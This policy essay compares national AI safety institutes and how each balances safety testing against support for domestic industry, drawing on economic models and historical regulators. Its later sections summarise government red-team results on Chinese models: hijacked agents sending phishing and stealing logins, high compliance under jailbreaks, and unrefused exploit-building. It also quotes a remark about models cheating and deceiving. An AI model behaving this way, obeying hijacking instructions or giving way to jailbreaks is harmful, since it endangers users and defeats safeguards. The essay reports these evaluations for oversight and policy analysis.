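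They acknowledge that supporting an industry would take UK AISI beyond its remit as a security research body and would need "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate". Part of the idea is older than they suggest. In the founding paper, the UK government said it looked forward to supporting Britain's "nascent AI assurance ecosystem" and promised to complement private testing firms instead of competing with them. But supporting firms whose expertise the institute wants to use is very different from helping them win contracts. If UK AISI gradually took on that role, project by project, it would have a competitiveness aim that no minister had announced.

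## The case for serving safety and domestic industry together

South Korea openly gave its AI Safety Institute the job of helping domestic firms. When it opened in November 2024, its first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to help local AI companies reduce risks that could hold back their "global competitiveness", "rather than working as a regulatory body" (The Korea Times, 2024). Governments in India, Australia and elsewhere also present safety work as something their own industry needs. In their view, a country that tests AI well will use more of it, so protecting the public and helping companies are largely the same task.

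### Exports, trust and local tests

A Korean company that sells AI in Europe has to comply with the EU's AI Act. Google can pay people to study each country's rules and run the required tests, but a start-up in Seoul usually can't. A public institute can do much of that work once and share it. Kim Myung-joo, the Korean institute's first director, said it would share solutions so that safety regulations "do not become obstacles" (The Asia Business Daily, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*).

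The American mandate also mentions foreign rules, but it directs the US institute to guard against burdensome ones. Kim planned to help firms cope with foreign rules, which suits a testing body much better because helping a company pass a test usually means finding and fixing faults. But a European regulator does not have to accept a Korean test, so exporters gain most if countries agree on how to test.

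Supporters also argue that people will not use AI they don't trust. India's government puts trust first among the seven principles in *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from its press office, PIB, and warns that without trust the benefits of AI "will not be realised at scale". Australian ministers Ayres and Charlton made a similar connection when they announced their country's institute in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, where they promised to keep Australians safe and then immediately discussed investment, productivity and living standards.

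British and American ministers have also used the trust argument, and the Indian and Australian versions are no better supported. Neither India nor Australia estimates how much an institute's work would raise adoption. Few customers in either country are likely to know that it has an institute. The effect is more plausible for professional buyers such as government departments. India's guidelines recommend training officials for "informed procurement", and an institute could help with that.

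The strongest of these arguments is the need for local tests. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. Australia's AI Safety Institute has contributed to joint exercises with other countries to test how AI works across languages. Singapore's institute led one of these exercises, which tested two open models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, and found that their safeguards worked better in some languages than others. Harms also vary by country. A test for racial bias in American lending will not show whether a model treats Indian applicants differently because of caste.

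Foreign developers have little commercial reason to do this work thoroughly, and foreign institutes have their own citizens to protect. But this is a reason to have a local institute whether or not it helps local industry. A safety test in Telugu benefits Telugu speakers most, and it is as useful on an American model as on an Indian one.

### Six mandates compared

None of the six institutes in the table can compel a developer to hand over or change a model. They differ more on the other four questions.

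| Institute | Risks | Main tasks | Who benefits | Reports to | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI safety broadly, including effects on society | Surveys, evaluation methods, standards | Government, and firms that follow its guidance | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Doubling its staff |
| South Korea | Dangerous model capabilities and other risks to the public | Evaluation, safety technology, policy research, help for domestic firms | The public and Korean AI firms | Science ministry, through a state research institute | Has a statutory basis; six technical evaluators |
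| Singapore | Weaknesses in AI models and the systems built on them | Testing methods, safe design, research for policy | Government, developers and testers | A university centre with government funding | Publishing advice on testing whole AI systems |
| India | "Any harm from the use of AI" | Indian tools and benchmarks, guidelines, training, preparation for new AI | Indian citizens, with the developing world in mind | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Not yet formally constituted in October |
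| Canada | Risks of advanced AI | Government and academic research on safety | Government, developers and the public | Department for innovation and economic development | Publishing advice on what evaluators should disclose |
| Australia | Emerging risks and real-world harms | Test models and applications, support regulators, shape governance | Australians | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Operating, with agreements with frontier developers |

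Most of these institutes answer to a ministry that also promotes industry or technology, so the minister who receives a worrying test result is often also responsible for economic growth. This placement alone proves little, since UK AISI spent its first two and a half years in a similar department.

Japan's institute is changing fastest. In 2024 it planned to rely on other countries' evaluations and do no research of its own. It now has 31 staff, expects 60 by the end of the year and wants about 200 in the long run. With that many people, it could do much of its own testing.

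Singapore and Canada both relied on existing research organisations. Singapore's government named a centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in May 2024. Canada launched its institute that November and runs much of the programme through a national research council and an independent research organisation. The institute received C$50 million over five years, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package that went mostly to computing power.

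In 2026 Singapore and Canada both published advice for other evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. Singapore's paper covers how to test a complete AI system in realistic conditions, whereas most existing methods test only the model inside it. Local firms that build products on somebody else's model need this kind of testing. Canada advises evaluators to publish as much as possible about their aims and methods, but to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard.

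Australia's institute leaves most direct help for companies to a partner, the National AI Centre, which turns the institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses. The institute analyses models, tracks the effects of AI on families and businesses, and gives technical advice to regulators, who already enforce laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection. This arrangement gives companies the benefit of the tests without requiring the institute to look after them as clients.

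In July 2026, Andrew Charlton, one of the two ministers who announced the Australian institute, called it "a national testing capability", by which he meant the capacity to assess AI, not Australian-made AI. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, reports Charlton's warning that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", and thinks the government needs to be more ambitious.

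### South Korea: what the law adds

When the South Korean government announced its plan for an institute in May 2024, it said the reasons were to lead in the global AI race and to limit the harm AI might do, according to The Asia Business Daily. By the autumn it had set the institute three goals, listed in the newspaper's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*: to improve scientific understanding of AI safety, develop safety policy, and support "domestic AI companies in securing safety".

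The third goal is worded more narrowly than Kim's talk of competitiveness. Helping a company make its product safe also protects the people who use it. At the opening, 24 companies, universities and institutes, including the technology firms Naver, KT and Kakao, signed an agreement to cooperate on research, policy and evaluation. Some of them develop the kind of AI the institute may have to assess.

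The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month after the institute opened, and the Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its first article joins the two aims. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act exists to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life "while strengthening national competitiveness".

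The rest of the Act keeps the aims further apart. According to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, it calls on the science minister to have an institute that researches safety risks and cooperates with others on them. In the English version from KLRI, a Korean legal research institute, the article on the safety institute follows those on committees and an AI policy centre. Support for industry has its own chapter, with articles on training data, help for organisations that adopt AI and special support for small firms. That chapter also includes an article on the "safe use" of AI, so the separation isn't complete. Still, helping companies is much more prominent in the institute's founding goals than in the law.

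The Act also gives the institute more protection than most of its counterparts have, because a minister cannot abolish its legal foundation with a press notice. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials considered the Act's safety obligations for frontier AI the first in the world. Those obligations give Korean developers a practical reason to want the institute's help at home as well as abroad.

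Its resources are much weaker than its legal position. In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker in the governing Democratic Party, obtained figures from the science ministry and the institute. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026), a Korean news report, compares them with figures for three other countries. According to its headline, Korea has only six safety evaluators.

| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget |
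|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | Not given | 8.9 billion won |
| UK | About 200, over 100 of them technical | Not given | About 121.6 billion won |
| US | 34 | 80 | About 23.2 billion won |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, then about 200 | Over 80 billion won, after a supplementary budget |

The staff figures cover different roles. Korea's six run tests on models, and the institute has other staff for policy and research. The fairest comparison is with Britain's hundred or more technical staff, which still leaves Korea far behind. The six have to find out whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons and whether users can get round its safeguards. They have five servers with AI chips, two of them rented, which Lee's office considers too few to test the largest models properly.

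The government is spending far more on building AI than on the institute. In 2027 it will start a project, with 4.7 trillion won of public investment, to develop a model that can compete with the best Chinese open models. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of this will buy 10,000 Nvidia chips and the rest will pay for training data. The total is more than 500 times the institute's 2026 budget, although the project will probably last several years.

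Lee wants to amend the Act to give the institute its own budget and control over hiring. It is currently part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory, and Lee argues that this makes it harder to recruit experts and assess AI independently. Kim told 김 that Britain is ahead in evaluation and that Korea is trying to catch up.

### India: a small part of a large mission

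India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with the slogan "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* lists computing power, Indian foundation models and money for start-ups, followed by tools for safe and ethical AI. The electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) gave Parliament the planned spending in *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024). A crore is ten million rupees, and the percentages are calculated from the ministry's figures.

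| Part of the mission | Five-year allocation (crore rupees) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, which develops Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up finance | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

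The mission set aside five times as much for overheads as for safety. It makes sense for computing to get more than safety, because computing power costs more than research projects and some of the computers could also run safety tests. But the safety budget was only 20.46 crore rupees over five years, or about $2.4 million when the ministry published the figures.

India's minister for electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute in January 2025, at the same event as a plan to offer Indian users more than 18,000 AI chips (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025). Its mandate is one of the broadest anywhere. IndiaAI makes the institute responsible for "protecting Indian citizens from any harm from the use of AI" and for safety research that suits the developing world. Its four tasks are to develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write guidelines for Indian conditions, train people,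 and prepare the country for the next generation of AI.

A central hub will assign work to partners, each of which will set up its own "cell" of the institute. The call for partners was open to companies and start-ups as well as universities, so an AI firm could end up running part of the body that studies AI safety. The design spreads the work across a large country and avoids the cost of a big headquarters, but it also makes the institute depend heavily on whoever applies.

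The research began before the institute was set up, and by December 2024 the ministry had chosen eight projects. At least three were about bias or fairness, including one on healthcare, and none of the titles mentions weapons or loss of control. India was therefore funding work on bias just before Britain excluded bias from its own institute's work. India's later guidelines are broader, and recommend human oversight to reduce the risk of losing control of AI in sensitive sectors.

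One of the seven principles in those guidelines, "Innovation over Restraint", is that officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution, "all other things being equal". Other things are rarely equal, so the principle may decide few cases. But it still favours innovation when officials are unsure, as they often will be with very new technology.

In October 2026, 20 months after Vaishnaw's announcement, the institute still did not formally exist. According to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said that month that 13 safety projects were under way and that more would follow "the formal constitution of the AI Safety Institute". In the same article Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complains that India has not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Indian benchmarks are part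 of the institute's first task, and the need for them is the best reason to have an Indian institute.

The mission has been slow in other areas too. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) found that the government cut planned spending on the mission for 2025–26 from 2,000 crore rupees to 800 crore. Even so, the mission had paid out more than 1,100 crore in computing subsidies, and over 85% of that went to Indian generative models, so those models had received at least 45 times the whole five-year allocation for safety.

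Work on domestic models has also produced visible results. The government had selected 20 Indian models for support by August 2026 (ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026) and launched another set in November (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Safety policy is moving more slowly. In early October, Vaishnaw called safety "the most important point" and promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). In early December the paper was late, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). A working institute would be the obvious body to assess those developments.

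### France and China: networks with two aims

France combined safety and support for domestic industry in how it organised its institute. In January 2025 it created INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, as a network of existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute and the national testing laboratory. Two parts of the state steer it: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise, which belongs to the economy ministry.

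With this arrangement, France didn't have to choose a single aim or recruit new staff. Officials concerned with cyberattacks and officials concerned with French companies both have a say in what INESIA does. The weakness is that they may disagree, and their nearest common superior is the prime minister, who has little time to settle arguments about test methods. INESIA was an active member of the international network of institutes in 2026.

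China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, also dates from early 2025. It too is a network, made up of universities, laboratories and policy institutes, and it gives China a body that can talk to foreign institutes. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. The difference may just be a courtesy to each audience, but it fits the official Chinese view that a country needs both.

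The association has no power over Chinese developers and, as of late 2026, no seat in the international network. The Chinese government took the country's most important step on AI safety that autumn during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, when it agreed with the United States to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents.

### The network drops "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Its mission statement describes the members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). India has announced an institute but is not a member.

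In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government explained in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflects "long-term priorities and pace of AI development", but gave no reason there for dropping "safety".

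British officials made most of the statements. Narayan, the AI minister, said the network's mission was "to make trust the foundation of progress". Adam Beaumont, then interim director of UK AISI, said the focus would be on helping partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". The announcement also repeated the familiar argument that public trust leads to adoption, jobs and business opportunities.

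The most likely reason for the change is that Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. Every member can accept the word "measurement", whatever it wants the measurements for. Oddly, the governments that speak most openly about helping industry, those of Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, all still have a "safety institute".

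The network's work since then matches its new name. Members met again in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, making evaluations comparable, and drawing out a model's full abilities. The guide is for independent evaluators, who UK AISI says play a crucial role in "promoting trusted adoption of AI". Exporters also need comparable tests, because a foreign buyer can make little use of a result from a method it doesn't recognise. Members plan to work on AI agents next.

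### Small budgets and foreign models

Most of these institutes are small, and a team of six evaluators can't keep up with every new model. Their defenders can answer that a small institute should use other countries' results instead of repeating British tests, and concentrate on its own country's languages, hospitals, banks and schools. INESIA's 2026 paper gives sensible advice for this situation, which is to identify the decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with a quick test and go deeper only if it finds something.

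That answer works for testing but less well once the institute also has to serve industry. Companies will ask for help every week, but nobody will complain if the institute skips a test. At an institute with a staff of six, a few requests from large firms could use up the time meant for testing dangerous capabilities. Japan has responded most convincingly, by paying for more people.

Another objection is that these institutes have no leverage over the companies that matter most, which are nearly all American or Chinese. In July 2026, for example, India was negotiating with the US government for access to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations use its Mythos model to secure their software. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that India wanted to test its critical digital infrastructure.

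Being unable to examine foreign models hampers an institute's work for industry as much as its work on safety. Many domestic firms build their products on these models, and the institute can't tell them much about what they are buying. Open models, including most of the leading Chinese ones, are available to anyone. For closed models, Australia relies on voluntary agreements with developers, as Britain does. South Korean law goes further by requiring foreign AI companies that operate there to name a local representative who deals with the government, but the requirement doesn't give the institute models to test.

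### Safety as a label

Critics can also say that "safety" in these mandates is industrial policy under a more respectable name. Their best evidence is India's budget, which gives safety 0.2% of the money for the country's AI mission. The government also took almost two years to set up an institute it had already announced, which shows that it does not consider safety urgent. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, warned in October that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world.

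The charge is less fair to South Korea, whose institute tests for the same dangers as the British one and is kept apart by law from most of the support for industry. It applies even less to Australia, which gave business guidance to a different body. A government can also sincerely want to serve both safety and domestic industry. A Korean official who wants products to be safe because safe products sell better is still sincere about safety.

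The two aims conflict when a test finds a fault in a domestic firm's model. An institute that serves both should tell the firm first, help it fix the fault, and publish the result if the public is at risk. Korea and India will soon have many chances to do this, because both governments are now paying for models that their institutes ought to test.

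## Whether one body can promote AI and assess it

Critics of a combined mandate expect that an institute which ministers judge by the success of domestic AI firms will test those firms less often, or describe what it finds more gently. Defenders expect that an institute with nothing to offer industry will see too few models, and understand them too poorly, to find much. An institute could have both problems at once.

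There is some evidence on whether one body can both promote AI and assess it. Economists have modelled what happens when one worker has two duties, several older agencies have combined promotion with assessment, and since 2025 the American institute has published reports on Chinese models that anyone can check for signs of bias.

### A model with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several duties, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores in basic skills. The teacher has a reason to work harder at those skills and to neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't cover. A flat salary can therefore produce better teaching than payment by results, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

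In the model, a worker adds effort to a task until the reward for a little more no longer exceeds the added burden. The model's results depend heavily on how work on one task changes the burden of the other. Two tasks compete if spending time on one makes it harder to find time for the other, and they help each other if work on one makes the other easier.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers, without the original's measurement errors and aversion to risk, shows how much this matters for an AI institute. Call the effort it puts into promotion e1 and the effort it puts into assessment e2. Ministers reward the institute with praise and money, at a rate of 1.0 for each unit of promotion and 0.8 for each unit of assessment. Suppose the tasks compete completely, so that the cost to the institute is (e1 + e2)²/2. It then chooses its efforts to maximise:

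1.0·e1 + 0.8·e2 − (e1 + e2)²/2

The cost depends only on total effort, so a unit of assessment costs the institute as much as a unit of promotion but earns less. The institute therefore does no assessment. It adds promotion until the cost of one more unit, which equals its total effort, reaches the reward of 1.0. Its effort is then 1 on promotion and 0 on assessment, although ministers valued assessment only slightly less than promotion.

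If the tasks go to two agencies instead, each with a cost of half its own effort squared, the promoter still supplies 1 unit and the assessor supplies 0.8. Some of this improvement comes from paying for a second agency, which raises the total cost from 0.5 to 0.82. Ministers could also keep one agency and cut the reward for promotion to 0.8. The agency would then supply 0.8 units in total and wouldn't care how it divided them, so it would follow instructions. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for flat salaries is similar.

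The result reverses if the tasks help each other. Let the cost be (e1² + e2²)/2 − 0.5·e1·e2, so that doing more of either task makes the other easier. A single agency then sets e1 = 1 + 0.5·e2 and e2 = 0.8 + 0.5·e1, which gives about 1.87 units of promotion and 1.73 of assessment. Two separate agencies would manage only 1 and 0.8, because neither benefits from the other's work.

Both cost formulas are special cases of (e1² + e2²)/2 + c·e1·e2, where c is positive if work on one task makes the other harder and negative if it makes the other easier.

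| Value of c | Relation between the tasks | One agency: promotion | One agency: assessment | Separate assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compete completely | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | Compete partly | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0 | Independent | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | Help each other | 1.87 | 1.73 | 0.80 |

So the useful question about a real institute is whether c is positive or negative, and the model cannot answer it.

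The model describes neglect better than softened findings because it treats assessment as effort. A crude way to include softening is to assume that each unit of assessment turns up bad news that reduces the praise the institute receives. If the loss is 0.3, the reward for assessment drops from 0.8 to 0.5. A single agency whose tasks help each other would still do 1.33 units of assessment, compared with 0.8 for a separate assessor. Separation would produce more assessment only if the loss exceeded 0.7. The formula still has no term for an agency that runs a test properly but withholds the result.

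Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest, and should restrict side activities most where the main work is hard to measure. Ministers can count export deals and new agreements with companies, but not the attacks that a good test prevented. By this reasoning, an assessment body should have few other duties, and another body should promote AI.

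The result about dividing tasks supports separation less than it appears to. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume identical workers and leave out any benefit from combining particular tasks, which is the benefit that supporters of a combined institute claim. Their evidence also comes from private firms, such as electronics companies that tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents where each person's sales were hard to measure. A government agency, by contrast, answers to several authorities, and its staff care about things other than the minister's approval.

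### Nuclear power and aviation

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission to encourage companies to develop nuclear power and also to license their reactors and protect the public from them. The commission had both jobs for twenty years. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill about 3,400 people. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory reworked the estimate in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors then planned and got far higher figures. The commission did not publish the new figures, and the papers became public only in 1973.

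The US Atomic Energy Commission paid for a competent assessment and then withheld a result that would have hurt the industry it was promoting. It had separated its regulatory staff from its promotional staff in 1961, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners.

Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of the rest. Evidently aware that a separate regulator might know too little, Congress gave the NRC its own research office and told other federal agencies to supply research when the NRC needed it.

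The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff in the split and at first kept some of the old agency's habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. The agency also still had to get much of its information from the companies it licensed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a better example of what changing a mandate's wording can do. From 1958, federal law made the agency responsible for both promoting civil aviation and keeping it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics blamed the double role for weak supervision of new low-cost airlines. That October, Congress passed a law with a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate", which put safety and security first and removed some of the language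 on promotion.

The change was smaller than its heading suggested. Federal law still directs the FAA's administrator to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text said they were addressing a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety, and did not intend to change the agency's organisation or functions.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. In September 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee concluded that this arrangement had built-in conflicts of interest, and that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. An assessor that relies on a company for knowledge can become lenient even without a mandate to promote the industry.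 An AI institute that gave up promotion but let developers design and run its tests would therefore still face the larger risk to its independence.

### Oil revenue and nuclear inspectors

Of the historical cases, the Minerals Management Service fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model best. The agency, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. Officials could count the billions of dollars a year that the leases and royalties brought in, but they had no way to count the blowouts that careful inspections had prevented.

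In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. On May 19, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service split into three, citing its "three distinct and conflicting missions". A presidential commission reported the following January that the pursuit of revenue had compromised safety. It also found that inspectors lacked money, training and technical knowledge as drilling moved into deeper water. An agency responsible only for safety might have missed the same warning signs if it had the same inspectors. The commission wanted better expertise as well as more independence.

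The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still has both roles. Under its statute, which took effect in 1957, the agency must "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It also inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Its promotional role has not stopped it from reaching unwelcome conclusions, and its board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993 and Iran in 2006.

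The IAEA's two jobs, promoting nuclear technology and inspecting its use, help each other because inspections are part of a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspectors and keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which the agency can help them use. An agency that only inspected would have less to offer them. The IAEA did miss Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, but mainly because its routine inspections covered sites that Iraq had declared.

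The combination also works better there because a promoter of nuclear power has little reason to hide a country's use of a power programme to build a bomb. Such a bomb would badly damage the case for nuclear power everywhere. The AEC's promoters, however, had a reason to hide an estimate of deaths from ordinary reactors. Something similar probably applies to AI. An American developer wants the government's help to stop foreign spies from stealing its model, and an institute can provide that help without embarrassing anyone. But if the developer's chatbot gives bad medical advice, the developer would much prefer that the institute not say so publicly.

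These cases are a biased sample, because commissions of inquiry investigate agencies after disasters, and an agency that does both jobs well attracts no such attention. The three American agencies could also license products or stop work, whereas an AI safety institute can usually only report its findings. Softening those findings can't by itself put an unsafe product on the market, but the institute has very little else to offer the public.

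### Which case is the American institute?

The American mandate requires CAISI (now CAISSI) to help industry, assess American and foreign systems, and defend US interests abroad. Some of this work clearly helps the testing. CAISI gets early access to models in return for helping developers fix them, and its testers learn something from each new model about the next.

Other parts of CAISI's work compete with testing for staff time. CAISI has only 34 staff, and measuring how widely companies have adopted Chinese models takes time they could spend testing a model for help with bioweapons. Publicly supporting American firms against rivals also takes time, and seems to teach the testers little.

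Outsiders can see how one body combines promoting AI with assessing it in the reports on Chinese models. The table covers four of these reports and sorts their main results by whether they mostly concern danger or rivalry.

| Report | Mainly about risk | Mainly about market rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Agents 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions; 94% compliance with openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models; four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives | Best US model ahead on almost every benchmark; one US model 35% cheaper on average; downloads up nearly 1,000% since January |
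| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 32% on hard hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5 | About 8 months behind overall; cheaper than a similar US model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Hacking skill similar to a US model from February; no refusals in 10 exploit-building tasks; more answers to sensitive biology questions than US models gave | Overall ability similar to a US model from December 2025; company worth $65 billion, with 2025 revenue of $105 million |
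| Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026, with UK AISI | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average; the best US models reached 28.5 | None |

The sorting is rough, because the length of a lag between models can serve either purpose. British testers treat the months open models take to catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare, while American officials can treat them as a competitive lead.

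### The DeepSeek report of 2025

The first report was the most openly competitive. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* opens by claiming that the Chinese models "lag behind" in performance, cost, security and adoption. Commerce Secretary Lutnick added that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

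The testers described the results more cautiously than the secretary did. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reports that they called the results preliminary and acknowledged known methodological limitations in their measurements. They also wrote that including models in the evaluation did not "assert their superiority over any other model". The secretary's summary is hard to reconcile with these caveats, and most people will have seen only the summary.

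The security findings are still the most useful part. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A business planning to let an agent read its email needs to know about a twelvefold difference in risk, whichever country the model comes from.

The finding on propaganda is weaker. A ratio of four to one means that the American models also repeated some of the misleading narratives, and NIST's summary gives no absolute rate for either group. Its key findings also do not include a test of whether American models repeat misleading claims that favor the US government. Such a test would be awkward for a government body to publish, but without one, the result measures one government's influence on AI rather than political slant in general.

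In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data, and accused the government of using fear to protect corporate power. He is right that the key findings include no backdoor, even though looking for backdoors is one of CAISI's tasks. The stolen login details came from attacks the testers staged, so they are evidence of poor resistance to attack, not of a Chinese plot.

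But DeepSeek's models can be unsafe without containing a backdoor, and the objection does not refute the figures on hijacking and jailbreaking. Hartford's charge is most persuasive as a criticism of how the results were framed. Lutnick used results about weak safeguards to support a claim about American dominance. The combined mandate thus gives readers who distrust that claim some reason to distrust the results too, even if no tester changed any numbers.

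### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the question of price

By May 2026 the tone had changed. CAISI (2026) described DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had tested, estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, and did not quote a minister.

To estimate a model's lag, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark task a difficulty δ. It assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, converts the abilities to a scale like the one used to rank chess players, and looks up when an American model first reached the assessed model's level. V4 scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about fourteen times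 V4's.

DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 roughly level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't look at the scores and then pick the tests on which V4 did badly. But the gap depends heavily on which tests it chose. V4 came within about six points of GPT-5.5 on every science and mathematics test. It fell far behind on hacking, on abstract reasoning and on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language (44% against 78%).

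There are innocent explanations for that pattern. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, and a private test is then the better measure. However, CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and V4's results for hacking and abstract reasoning each come from a single benchmark. The hacking score is also an estimate from a subset of the tasks. Another equally reasonable set of tests could raise or lower the eight-month estimate.

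In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. In 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini after excluding American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks and those that charged significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers bill. Excluding the expensive American models before comparing prices makes American AI look more competitive than it otherwise would.

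UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 instead, because the two had similar hacking skill. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times V4's $0.28. Both comparisons are legitimate, but CAISI's is more useful to a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model, and UK AISI's to a defender who wants to know what an attack costs.

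CAISI did publish a result that favoured the Chinese model and stated it in a heading, which a body writing only to promote American products would have had no reason to do.

### The GLM reports

CAISI's later reports focus more on danger. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused to build a working exploit when the task included no such purpose. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

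Some of the findings were favorable to Z.ai. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, and public jailbreaks often made its answers about both hacking and biology less detailed. CAISI (2026) included the model's greater resistance to hijacking and jailbreaking in its short public summary, though a promoter of American AI could easily have left it out.

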